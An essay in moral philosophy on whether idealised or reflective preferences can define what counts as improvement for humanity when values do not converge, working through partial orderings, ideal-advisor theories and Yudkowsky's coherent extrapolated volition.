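# Can idealised preferences say what counts as improvement for humanity when values do not converge?

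## What it would mean for humanity to get better or worse

Anyone who claims that humanity has progressed judges a later state of the world to be better than an earlier one. The idea of progress became prominent in the eighteenth century, when the French writers Turgot and Condorcet expected scientific discovery and political freedom to strengthen each other and improve human life over the long run. Neither defined human well-being rigorously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Enlightenment thinkers mostly assumed that freedom was the measure of every civilisation, and judged societies built around honour or loyalty to be backward. Few philosophers today believe that a single measure is enough.

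Whether humanity has improved can depend on the measure used. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that animal farming, which condemns tens of billions of animals a year to misery, may cause enough suffering to outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. Someone who gives animals little weight can accept the same facts and still conclude that the world has improved enormously.

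One way to handle such disputes is to ask what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If everyone's answers then matched, "better for humanity" would naturally mean higher on the ranking that everyone shares. If the answers still differed, it would be harder to say whether "better" and "worse" mean anything for humanity as a whole and, if they do, how much they would help anyone decide what to do.

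### What people want and what they would want

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's comparison, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", and distinguishes this from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. Most of the difficulty in using preferences to define improvement for humanity is in getting from the first kind of statement to the second.

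People's actual preferences are a poor starting point because some of them rest on mistakes. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly believes that B is, so he asks for B, which would do almost nothing for him. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. Harsanyi thinks ethics should go by the informed preference. This is attractive because it corrects Ron's mistake without overruling him, since the standard is still his own wish to get well.

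A person might lack more than facts. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which describes a view held by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists three ways to extend someone's thinking: more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and more self-understanding, perhaps with some extra self-control. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might change his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation, even if he learned nothing new about the family.

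*Idealised preferences*, then, are what a person would want if they were better informed, had more time to think and knew themselves better. Theories differ on the exact conditions, but on all of them, as Harsanyi concedes, nobody can observe an idealised preference. We can hear Ron ask for B, but his preference for A is a theoretical construct, which we infer from medicine and from what we know of him. The inference is safe in a case of pneumonia, but far from safe on questions such as how much liberty a society should give up for the sake of its traditions.

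An *endpoint of reflection* is a set of preferences that a person could settle on after idealisation. Even one person may have several endpoints, perhaps because the order in which she meets the arguments affects which one she reaches.

*Full convergence* would mean that everyone's idealised preferences rank all possible worlds the same way. *Partial convergence* means that the idealised preferences of everyone, or nearly everyone, agree on some comparisons between worlds and not on others.

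### Three people and five worlds

In a small example of the weaker condition, Ana, Ben and Chi have each learned every relevant fact and reflected for as long as they wished, and each has reached a single endpoint. They compare five worlds. S is today's world, H is today's world without one major disease, L has more personal liberty than S, T has more tradition than S, and R is ruin.

| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
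|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | L | H | T | S | R |
| Ben | T | H | L | S | R |
| Chi | H | T | L | S | R |

Five worlds make ten pairs, and the three people agree on seven of them. All three rank H, L and T above S, and all four of those worlds above R. They disagree on the other three pairs. Ana prefers L to both H and T, while Ben and Chi prefer both H and T to L. Ben prefers T to H, while Ana and Chi prefer H to T.

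The *intersection ordering* keeps only the comparisons on which every admissible viewpoint agrees, which here are the seven undisputed pairs. It puts R at the bottom, S above R, and H, L and T above S, with no order among those three. A move from S to H, L or T is up, a move from S to R is down, and a move from H to L or from L to T is neither.

Which changes count as agreed improvements depends on what counts as an "admissible viewpoint". Here each person supplies one viewpoint, but if Ana could have settled on either of two endpoints, both might count. Admitting another viewpoint can remove agreed comparisons but cannot add any. Suppose a fourth person, Dov, cares about farmed animals as much as *No Easy Eutopia* suggests one should, and expects a healthier human population to eat more of them. Dov might put H below S. His dissent alone would then mean that the cure for a major disease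 no longer counted as an agreed improvement.

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if at least one person prefers it and nobody disprefers it. Before Dov arrives, the move from S to H is a Pareto improvement. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible worlds from which no Pareto improvement is possible. If all five worlds are feasible, the frontier for Ana, Ben and Chi consists of H, L and T.

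Whether a change counts as a gain or a loss also depends on the *baseline*, the starting point or fallback people measure it from. World H is a gain for everyone when measured from S but a loss for Ben when measured from T. Ben ranks the worlds the same way in both cases, but he would welcome H in the first and resist it in the second.

### A direction without a destination

The intersection ordering gives a *direction of improvement*, a ranking of some changes as better and others as worse. It need not rank every pair of worlds, and it has no best world.

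The formal idea behind this is a *partial ordering*, a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Blackorby (2018), in *Preordering*, defines a close relative as a relation that is reflexive and transitive but not necessarily complete. Reflexive means that everything is at least as good as itself. Transitive means that if H is at least as good as S, and S at least as good as R, then H is at least as good as R. Complete would mean that for any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other. A direction doesn't need completeness, but it does need some protection against cycles, because a ranking that put A above B, B above C and C above A would lead people back to where they started. The intersection ordering avoids such cycles because if everyone ranks A above B and B above C, and each person's ranking is transitive, then everyone ranks A above C.

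The most important distinction here is between optimal and maximal options, which Amartya Sen draws in *Reason and Justice* (2016). An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. When x and y are both better than z, and neither is at least as good as the other, x and y are both maximal and neither is optimal. H, L and T are in this position. Sen rejects the common assumption that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it has found an optimal option.

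Sen's example concerns one person, Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as hard as anyone could and still be unable to say that either outcome is at least as good as the other. Yet he can say firmly that losing Nineveh is better than losing all of Syria. The gap in his ranking does not stop him from ranking other outcomes, or from acting. Sen recalls Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, although either would have fed it.

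Unlike Ashraf's gap, the one among Ana, Ben and Chi appears only when their rankings are combined, because each person's own ranking is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes incompleteness that has exactly one resolution, usually because someone has not yet learned or thought enough, from incompleteness that could be resolved in several ways and incompleteness that cannot be resolved. More reflection should remove gaps with a single resolution, but there is no such expectation for Ana and Ben, who have already done all the reflecting they want to do.

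It is a mistake to treat unranked worlds as equally good. Let H+ be H plus a cure for hay fever, and suppose all three people prefer it to H. If H and L were equally good, H+ would have to be better than L. But Ana cares much more about liberty than about hay fever and still prefers L to H+, so H+ and L remain unranked.

Philosophers of progress have reached a similar conclusion in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on progress, Philip Kitcher contrasts "progress from" with "progress to". In "progress from", a society identifies a problem and solves it without aiming at a final state. Musschenga and Meynen (2021), in *Moral Progress*, hold that progress depends on whether the end state is better than the initial state, so not every step has to be an improvement. On this view, the change from S to H would count as progress even if it included some years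 that everyone found worse than S.

The same encyclopedia entry reports a doubt about whether humanity is the right subject of such claims. On an evolutionary view, groups adapt to local conditions, and what happens to one may have little causal connection with what happens to a distant one, so it makes little sense to speak of a single path of improvement for the species. Even within one culture, gains in one domain may come with losses in another. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that trade brings material progress but arguably also moral loss, because it widens inequalities of wealth and status. The point about causal connection is a stronger objection to a shared history of progress than to the comparison of worlds, since Ana can rank S and H without supposing that every society in them develops in the same way. The point about mixed gains and losses is harder to answer, because each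 person has to weigh them to rank whole worlds, and different people will weigh them differently.

### Four possible answers

What could "better for humanity" mean, then, if full convergence fails? There are at least four answers, and each of them owes an argument.

A sceptic would say the phrase means nothing. Something can be better by Ana's standards or by Ben's, but there is no further fact about humanity. Arbital gives this view some support, since it ties the meaning of "right" to the result of extending one particular person's thinking at one particular time. That leaves open what the word could mean for a group whose results differ. But the sceptic still has to show why disagreement about L and T should make the claim that R is worse than S meaningless. The sceptic might insist that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade anyone who is not making a mistake. Arbital points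 out that an agent that cares only about making paperclips could reject every moral argument without any error of reasoning, so under this rule no moral argument would be valid, about humanity or anything else.

The agreement answer holds that "better for humanity" means better according to everyone's idealised preferences. On this view H is better than S and R is worse, but H and L are unranked. Its defenders have to show that billions of people would agree on enough for the ordering to be useful, say whose viewpoints are admissible, and defend the veto it gives each person. Suppose Ana would gain enormously from moving from H to L and Ben minds only slightly. The intersection ordering leaves H and L unranked, just as it would if Ana and Ben both had equally large stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same complaint about relying on Pareto efficiency alone, which can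 let a small disadvantage outweigh a large advantage. Requiring the agreement of only nearly everyone would soften the veto, but defenders would then have to say how many dissenters one may ignore.

On the weighing answer, the better world is the one with the higher weighted sum of people's preferences, so any two worlds can be compared. But the rankings in the table do not contain enough information to calculate that sum. Suppose everyone gives three points to their first choice, two to their second, one to their third and none to S. H then has 7 points, T has 6 and L has 5. If Ana instead cares far more about liberty and gives L ten points rather than three, her ranking stays the same, but L wins with 12. Anyone who defends the weighing answer must therefore show that Ana's ten points and Ben's three are amounts of the same thing, and must justify the weight given to each person's score.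 Utilitarians have used an imaginary unit, the "utile", and cost-benefit analysts use money, but there is often no agreement on how to convert preferences into such units.

On the procedural answer, "better for humanity" means whatever a fair procedure would produce. Kitcher's procedure is an ideal conversation among everyone affected, with full information and mutual sympathy, and the justified solution is the one they would all endorse. A simpler procedure is a vote. In either case, someone has to show that the procedure is fair, that it reaches a result, and that an equally fair one would not reach a different result. This is difficult even with only Ana, Ben and Chi. They tie three ways if each names a favourite, but H beats both L and T by two to one if they vote on pairs. If Ben had ranked L above H, with T still first, the majority preferences would have formed a circle, with L preferred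 to H, H to T, and T to L.

Idealising the procedure does not obviously help. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice in an "original position", in which nobody knows their own interests or place in society. Sen doubts that they would all choose the same principles, because people can agree that equality and liberty both matter and still weigh them differently. A conversation may produce agreement when a vote doesn't, because it can change what the participants want. Its defenders must then also explain why the new rankings have more authority than the old ones. Ana, Ben and Chi had already reflected on theirs as much as they wished.

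## One person's preferences after reflection

In the example, Ana, Ben and Chi each had a single ranking by assumption. Reflection might lead a real person to any of several different rankings, and it would then be hard to say what is better even for her, let alone for humanity.

Ron's request for the wrong medicine showed why one might not rely on actual preferences. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes a similar point about moral views. If something were wrong for you exactly when you disapproved of it, nobody could make a moral mistake, and there would be no point in thinking further.

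### What an informed self would want

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton starts with a person's present desires and circumstances. He then imagines a counterpart who has full and vivid information about that person's situation and makes no errors of reasoning, and asks what the counterpart would want the original person to want or pursue. This last step matters because the two need different things. For example, a lost person should want a map even though his fully informed counterpart has no use for one.

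Railton also thinks that a person's good must not be "intolerably alienating" to him. David Sobel argues in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that an informed desire can pass this test even if the person doesn't have it yet. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may not want any, but if he would love it, it already suits him. Loeb (1995) is less optimistic. He thinks no single theory can do justice to both of the intuitions that make such theories attractive, one of which is that a person's good must be able to motivate him.

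David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), requires less knowledge than Railton does. He holds that valuing something means wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. For Lewis, something is a value if we would value it once we had imagined it as fully and accurately as possible. As Sobel points out, Lewis's informed person only needs to imagine the options correctly, not to know every truth. Lewis's definition of a value leaves open how many people "we" covers.

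### Must rational people agree?

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) has a stricter condition. Smith holds, roughly, that a person has a normative reason to do something in certain circumstances if a fully rational version of her would want her to do it in those circumstances. He adds that all fully rational people would have to want the same thing for those circumstances. Suppose Ana and Ben were both fully rational, but Ana wanted a society like theirs to choose liberty and Ben wanted it to choose tradition. The difference could come only from the desires they happened to start with, which Smith thinks is too arbitrary to give anyone a reason. On his view, if fully rational people don't converge, there are no normative reasons at all.

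Smith can accommodate differences in taste by counting tastes among a person's circumstances. Rational people could all agree that anyone who hates pineapple has a reason not to eat it. But this does little to help with Ana and Ben's case, because saying that people who care most about liberty have a reason to promote it, and likewise for tradition, means accepting that reasons differ between people.

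Sobel disputed the convergence claim in a 1999 paper, *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* He later described subjectivism as the view that something is good for a person because of an attitude that reason alone does not require her to have. On that view, information can correct mistakes about L and T, but two people who understood both perfectly could still want different things. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects to Smith on different grounds. He denies that responding to a moral reason is like seeing a colour, because a responsible person judges reasons in the light of several moral considerations at once. If that is right, ideal agents might see all the same considerations and weigh them differently.

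The relativist accepts this and says that Ana has a reason to prefer L and Ben has a reason to prefer T. A person's reasons need not change with every mood. Arbital ties what is right for each person to her mind at a particular moment, so killing would still be wrong if she later took a pill that made her want to kill people. Relativism is also compatible with full information. Norlin (1995) notes that people tend to confuse knowing everything with reaching a standpoint from which things look the same to everyone, although one can believe that full knowledge is possible without believing that such a standpoint exists.

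Smith's condition rules out less if applied to one comparison at a time. If all rational agents would prefer today's world to ruin, they have converged on that comparison, and there is a reason to prevent ruin even if they never agree about liberty and tradition.

### Whether one mind can compare two lives

All of this assumes that a fully informed self is possible. Fifteen years before he defended idealisation, Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach was unworkable. To compare two lives fairly, the informed self has to know what it is like to live each one, but having some experiences prevents having others. In one of his examples, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a kiss would be like for a person who has never had one.

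*Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of the argument, considers two ways to avoid this problem. A "serial" self would live one life after another and remember them all, so it would not experience the later lives as a newcomer would. An "amnesiac" self would forget each life before starting the next. It would experience each one afresh, but its judgements at different times might conflict, and it is unclear which should take precedence. Murphy (1999) quotes a passage from Sobel that expresses the underlying worry that the limits full information removes help to shape our ability to value things.

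Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that the idea is coherent. In Norlin's summary of her example, choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing a life of sympathetic attention to others over one of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference between them.

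Rosati also doubts that people would care what the adviser wanted. The adviser must empathise with a person's friends to understand how much blunt criticism hurts them. If the person lacks empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order what a chocolate-obsessed double would. Rosati objects partly that the theory ties a person to her current motivations and neglects her ideals about whom to become. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers that those ideals are part of her motivations, so an adviser can take them into account.

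Norlin thinks Rosati shows that a coherent adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. *Against utilitarianism* also reports Anton Tupa's reply that one can judge a life by knowing the facts about it, without taking up its point of view. That seems more plausible for a life of constant pain than for the experience of a first kiss. A safer reply is to require less information. Norlin suggests that the informed self need only know everything the person is capable of knowing, which would avoid Rosati's objection. But Loeb points out that if only the science of a person's own day counted, her good would depend implausibly on when she lived.

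A dispute among readers of *Against utilitarianism* shows how far the objection holds. One reader says that he can obviously judge a day spent with a good book to be better than a day of beatings by angry baboons. Another replies that he can tell that a program consisting only of the command "halt" will halt, but this doesn't mean he has solved the halting problem. (Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.) Both are right, because there may be no method for comparing every pair of lives, but many pairs are easy to compare, and a partial ordering only has to rank those.

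### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

Even if a well-informed self is possible, David Enoch asks in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why anyone who thinks that desires create value should care what this self wants. He compares idealisation to putting fresh batteries in a watch. We replace the batteries because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, a failing battery could not make it wrong. Subjectivists think that desires determine what is good in much the same way, so Enoch sees no reason for them to improve the desires first. Their motive is to avoid the absurd results of relying on actual desires, but he thinks it is ad hoc to idealise merely for that purpose.

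Sobel replies that the informed self does have an independent fact to get right, namely what the option would be like. A careful ice-cream taster cleans her palate between flavours, comes to each one equally hungry and varies the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. She can take these precautions without knowing which flavour she will prefer, and they make sure that her preference responds to the ice cream. Similarly, a woman might long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, in which case she in a sense wants the marriage she imagines and not the one she would actually have.

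Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel does give subjectivists a good reason to want accurate information, but much less reason to want the other conditions that theorists usually add. The need for accurate information does not explain why the informed self should be calm, why its preferences should be consistent, or how it should settle a conflict between two things the person wants for their own sake. Sobel also concedes that his rationale weakens where the options cannot be forecast perfectly, and his own earlier paper suggests that this may happen quite often.

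### Too many ideal selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) worries that a person may have many possible ideal selves, with no fact that determines which one counts. One problem is that the order of reflection can matter. Someone who reads a book and then has a certain experience may end up with very different values from someone who does the same things in the reverse order. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may regard it as brainwashing, but once he has read it, he will think it showed him a better way to live. It is then unclear whether the book corrected his values or replaced them.

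Full information creates a further problem, because no human brain could hold it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version prefers a universe of intricate machines and ricocheting light to a world of happy puppies, and cannot explain why in terms Carlsmith understands. He could take the preference as wisdom, or as a sign that the idealisation went wrong.

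An account of a person's preferences after reflection needs a standard for which ways of changing her mind count as reflection. Facts about the world don't supply one, because they don't show why she should trust what she thinks when she is calm over what she thinks when she is emotional. Her present views about how to reflect might supply one, but they may conflict, and relying on them would treat her as infallible about the one procedure used to judge all her other attitudes. Asking which procedure she would choose after idealisation is no better, because a procedure that brainwashed her could also convince her that it had enlightened her.

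Carlsmith considers some replies in defence of idealisation. Perhaps a wide range of procedures would lead to roughly the same place. Even if they didn't, a concept can be vague and still useful, as "bald" is. For example, Carlsmith doubts that many of his plausible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to devote his life to doing so, even though those selves disagree about other things.

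Carlsmith himself concludes that ideal selves are only advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, even if every form of reflection leads to it. Agreement among ideal selves can't answer this objection, because the objection is to their authority. But their agreement is still useful to a person who trusts better-informed versions of herself more than her present judgement.

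### A person as a set of endpoints

Carlsmith's bricks suggest a way to repair the theory. One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* proposes that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, the two lives are incomparable for her. This is the intersection ordering applied to one person. X is better for her than Y if and only if she would rank X above Y at every endpoint she could reach by admissible reflection.

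Suppose Mira is a bored accountant who could stay in her present job, take a research post, move home to look after her parents, or accept a well-paid job abroad. Reflection would lead her to one of three endpoints, depending on what she reads and whom she meets first. The table shows how she would score each option out of ten at each endpoint.

| | Endpoint 1 | Endpoint 2 | Endpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
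| Research post | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Move home | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Present job | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Job abroad | 2 | 5 | 4 |

All three endpoints rank the research post and the move home above both the present job and the job abroad, which settles four of the six pairs. They differ on whether research is better than moving home, and on whether the job abroad is better than the present job. So Mira would do better to leave her job for research or for home, but the endpoints don't settle which of the two is better. If the job abroad is her only alternative, they don't settle whether she should leave, even though two of the three rank it above her present job.

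One might instead weight the endpoints, perhaps because one of them seems more truly Mira's. If their scores are on a common scale, research beats the present job by 5, 4 and 4 points, so it wins by at least 4 under any set of weights. Whether research beats home depends on the weights. Home wins if all three endpoints count equally, but research wins if endpoint 1 has 60 per cent of the weight and the others have 20 per cent each. One option beats another under every weighting exactly when it scores higher at every endpoint. The four settled pairs can therefore be ranked without knowing which ideal self is the real Mira.

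The repair is useful only if the endpoints agree on some rankings. If each endpoint were equally likely to rank any two options either way, independently of the others, three endpoints would agree on a given pair a quarter of the time, and ten would agree one time in 512. Mira's endpoints probably agree more often than that because they all develop from the same person, but how much more often is an empirical question. The amount of agreement matters even more for humanity, because an ordering that respected every endpoint of every person would give each endpoint a veto.

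As with Dov, one more viewpoint can undo settled comparisons. If Mira could reach a fourth endpoint only through a blow to the head, and it ranked the job abroad first, including it would leave only two of her four settled comparisons. Arbital's proposal is meant to exclude anything that merely hacks the brain, such as a pattern of rotating spirals. Carlsmith considers a rule against methods of persuasion that would work whatever their content. But that rule would exclude the attachment people often form to whichever town they grow up in, which few would want to dismiss as brainwashing. It would also let in the egoist novel, which persuades people through its content. So treating Mira as a set of endpoints still requires a judgement about what counts as reflection. She can stay unsure about borderline cases, though, because she can include them all and rely on whatever comparisons survive.

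### A stable direction without a limit

If Mira would keep changing her mind for as long as she reflected, then *E* is empty and the definition fails. Every member of an empty set trivially prefers X to Y, and also trivially prefers Y to X.

Defining the ordering by paths of reflection is better. X is better for Mira than Y if, on every admissible path, she eventually ranks X above Y and never stops doing so. Her other preferences can keep changing. The ordering is still transitive, because once she always ranks X above Y and Y above Z, she must also always rank X above Z. This requires only that there is at least one admissible path.

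A more modest claim is that reflection has a stable direction at first, even if it has no single limit. Suppose Mira were twice as intelligent and had ten times as much information and time to think. Her preferences might then change in much the same way whatever order she considered things in. With unlimited reflection, though, small differences in that order could lead her to very different preferences.

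A direction like this can be useful even when the endpoints differ. Suppose Mira gives 2 per cent of her income to charity, and at three endpoints of reflection she would favour giving 10, 15 and 40 per cent. If at each endpoint she would prefer figures closer to the one she favours there, then at all three she would prefer giving 10 per cent to giving 2. There is no single right figure for her, but "give more" is good advice until she reaches 10 per cent, after which giving more would be worse by her preferences at the first endpoint.

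The claim is true only if a moderate amount of reflection would change her preferences in mostly the same ways whatever order she did it in, and further reflection would leave most of those changes in place. It would be false if the direction of the changes depended on which book she read first, or if she usually reversed her early conclusions later. It would also be false if reflection were like a random walk, a comparison the research organisation Forethought has used, because the direction of her early steps would not predict the direction of later ones.

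Part of this is testable. Researchers could give people the same facts and arguments in different orders and see whether their preferences change in the same ways. But no one can encounter the same material for the first time in two different orders, so the researchers would have to compare different people, and the group averages could be similar even if the order had pushed individuals in opposite directions. It is harder to test whether the changes last, because an experiment can show whether changes from the first week are still there in the second month, but not whether they would survive a thousand years of thought.

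Even if the early direction is stable, why should reflection stop after a moderate amount? Carlsmith finds every stopping point arbitrary. If ten copies of him may think for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies for a billion? One answer is to stop where the paths separate, because after that Mira would learn of several people she might become but not which one to be. But all the paths might lead her to the same conclusion early on and later lead her to reject it. The early agreement would then be a mistake, and stopping there would preserve it. So Mira can rely on moderate reflection only for comparisons that longer reflection would not overturn, and she can never be certain which those are.

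## Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

Mira can act on the comparisons her endpoints share, even though they disagree about the rest. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed something similar for all of humanity. Yudkowsky was asking what people should want from a machine far more intelligent than themselves. He distrusted any list of moral principles, including one of his own, because a mistake in it might last for ever. So he suggested that the machine work out what humanity would want on reflection, and act on that.

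### What the machine would extrapolate

Yudkowsky's Fred makes the same kind of mistake as Harsanyi's Ron. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His idealised preference is for box B, and Yudkowsky calls this preference Fred's "volition". To extrapolate a volition is to work out what it is.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Knowing more would get Fred the diamond he wants. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see a simpler way after another week's thought. The last phrase covers desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred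 never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.

Yudkowsky adds the condition that people had "grown up farther together". We change one another's minds, so he does not want to model who each of us would become alone in a padded cell. This condition makes agreement more likely, because people who grow up together tend to share values. But if Ana and Ben would agree about liberty and tradition after a thousand years in the same village, their agreement may come more from living there than from their own values.

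The machine would extrapolate the volition only of people who are alive when it starts. Chimpanzees and future generations would have a say only if those people, on reflection, wanted to give them one.

Yudkowsky lists three things that weaken an extrapolated result, though he calls the list ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Mira's volition has spread on whether research is better than moving home. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a man would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, the answer would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.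 Fred's rejection of his own plan to kill Steve is at a medium distance.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to help a friend like Fred should extrapolate only a short distance from what he says he wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky's reasons are that humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He would allow a machine to extrapolate further, but his limits on people mean that, even on his own view, CEV doesn't permit a government to overrule its citizens by appealing to what their idealised selves would want.

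### Why a "no" needs less agreement than a "yes"

*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's volitions, provided that those volitions have little spread or muddle on the matter and no strong disagreement counters them. It increases as more people agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and it decreases as more people object. Unlike in majority voting, a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent.

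It is also different from the intersection ordering, in which Dov could undo a comparison by himself. Under CEV his objection would count for more or less depending on how strongly he held it and how much everyone else wanted the cure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, applies this to cruelty to animals. Few people in a rich future would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. (Thomas Cederborg has pointed out that one way of giving minorities such influence would let a spiteful one hold everybody else to ransom.)

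CEV therefore combines the agreement answer with the weighing answer, so it also faces the difficulty of comparing how much different people care. Emotion and settled philosophy may even favour different wishes. If Ana feels passionately about liberty and Ben has held a calm, worked-out view about tradition for forty years, it is unclear whose wish is stronger.

CEV requires more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. If humanity has a thousand possible futures, preventing one leaves 999 open, but bringing one about closes the other 999. Yudkowsky therefore holds that people need less consensus the narrower the range of futures they want to avoid, and more consensus the narrower the range they want to steer into. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no".

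For example, there might be an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the prediction turned out to be wrong, we would have lost little by saving them.

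The rule is harder to apply to Ana and Ben, because the width of a range depends on how one divides the possibilities. Ben could say that he objects to only one reform out of a thousand, which leaves 999 options open. Ana could reply that he wants to keep society in one particular state, which is about as narrow as a target can be. To decide between them, the machine would need a way to measure ranges of futures, and people who disagree about liberty and tradition may well disagree about that too.

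### Agreement in places

Given Ana, Ben and Chi's rankings, CEV would rule out R, and would favour the move from S to H if they wanted it strongly enough. It would not choose between L and T just because someone had to choose. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the machine to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

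CEV is therefore a theory of partial convergence. Yudkowsky does not expect all moral disagreement to disappear. He considers it "quite unlikely" that there is a grand unifying theory of what people should do, and thinks they will have to settle some questions by making a decision.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of the proposal before he published it. He had confused a description of a good world to live in with a first step towards finding out what kind of world people want. The rules about coherence and influence might be too conservative for that first step, because if every change requires a compromise, people who want to abolish the rule of compromise must first compromise about that. He therefore demoted these rules to optional features of a good world, and suggested that a sufficiently strong win might be allowed to rewrite the whole procedure. The definition of CEV still counts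 only wishes that cohere, but a minority protected by the easier "no" could lose that protection if a large enough majority voted the rule away.

Yudkowsky thinks humanity might end up giving each person what she would want on reflection, with no collective procedure, but he would not start there. Somebody has to decide how people's separate wishes interact, and a system made only of individual volitions could never revise that decision. A collective procedure could turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse.

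### When wishes fail to cohere

To explain what should happen when people's extrapolated wishes conflict, Arbital gives the example of a machine that might turn everyone into paperclips. If nearly everyone would want to avoid this, but people would still like different pizza toppings, the machine should prevent it without interfering in their choice of toppings.

In another example, two people ask for juice, but both must be given the same kind. A helpful friend would bring a kind that both like and that isn't poisonous. If no such kind exists, the friend should look for one that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and perhaps flip a coin to decide who gets their way. This is sensible but goes beyond coherence, because the two people agree only that they don't want poison. Choosing a juice that one of them doesn't much mind involves weighing their preferences, and the coin flip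 is a fair procedure. Pizza toppings need neither, because each person can have a different one. So CEV alone can guide action on shared wishes and separable ones, but not on choices that people must make together and disagree about.

Arbital also says that the machine needs an abstract criterion for "valid directions of progress" in values. Its examples are changes of moral belief that come from knowledge, argument and self-understanding, the same three sources as in its account of one person. Without such a criterion, the ancient Greeks might have told their machine to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have had to live with the result. Letting values drift would be no better, since not every change is an improvement. Predicting what people will believe in a thousand years wouldn't work either, because by then they might have damaged their own minds by accident.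 Defining progress as movement towards liberal democratic values would assume that we already know the destination.

This criterion lets someone identify a direction without knowing where it ends. An ancient Greek who could not have imagined the modern world might still have agreed that he should give up a belief if it depended on a false account of foreigners. But the criterion applies to changes of mind, while a direction of improvement ranks worlds. To rank worlds, we also need to know which ones people would prefer after all the valid changes, and whether those preferences agree.

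Arbital argues that if people's extrapolated volitions agreed on nothing at all, we should suspect that we had construed volition in a silly way. It would be very surprising if there were no sense in which people want to avoid becoming paperclips, so the method of extrapolation would more likely have gone wrong.

This looks suspiciously convenient, because if every failure to find agreement shows only that someone chose the wrong method, no result could count against the claim that people's volitions cohere. Someone who kept rejecting methods until one found agreement could end up with a method whose flaws had produced that agreement. A note on Arbital warns of this danger: a project that needed a dozen attempts to define CEV would probably stop at the first version whose flaws were hidden.

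Part of the reply is reasonable. "Do what people would want on reflection" is an aim, and an aim can be useless or misguided but not false. It could be false, though, that at least one reasonable way of extrapolating people's wishes would reveal important agreement. To test this claim fairly, one would have to choose the method before seeing whether it produced agreement. One could check methods against clear individual cases, such as Fred's box or a glass of juice that the drinker doesn't know is poisoned. If no method that passed those checks revealed agreement among people, the claim would have failed. Arbital accepts this in principle, since it allows that every reasonable construal might fail and that we would then need a different idea of what it means to help people.

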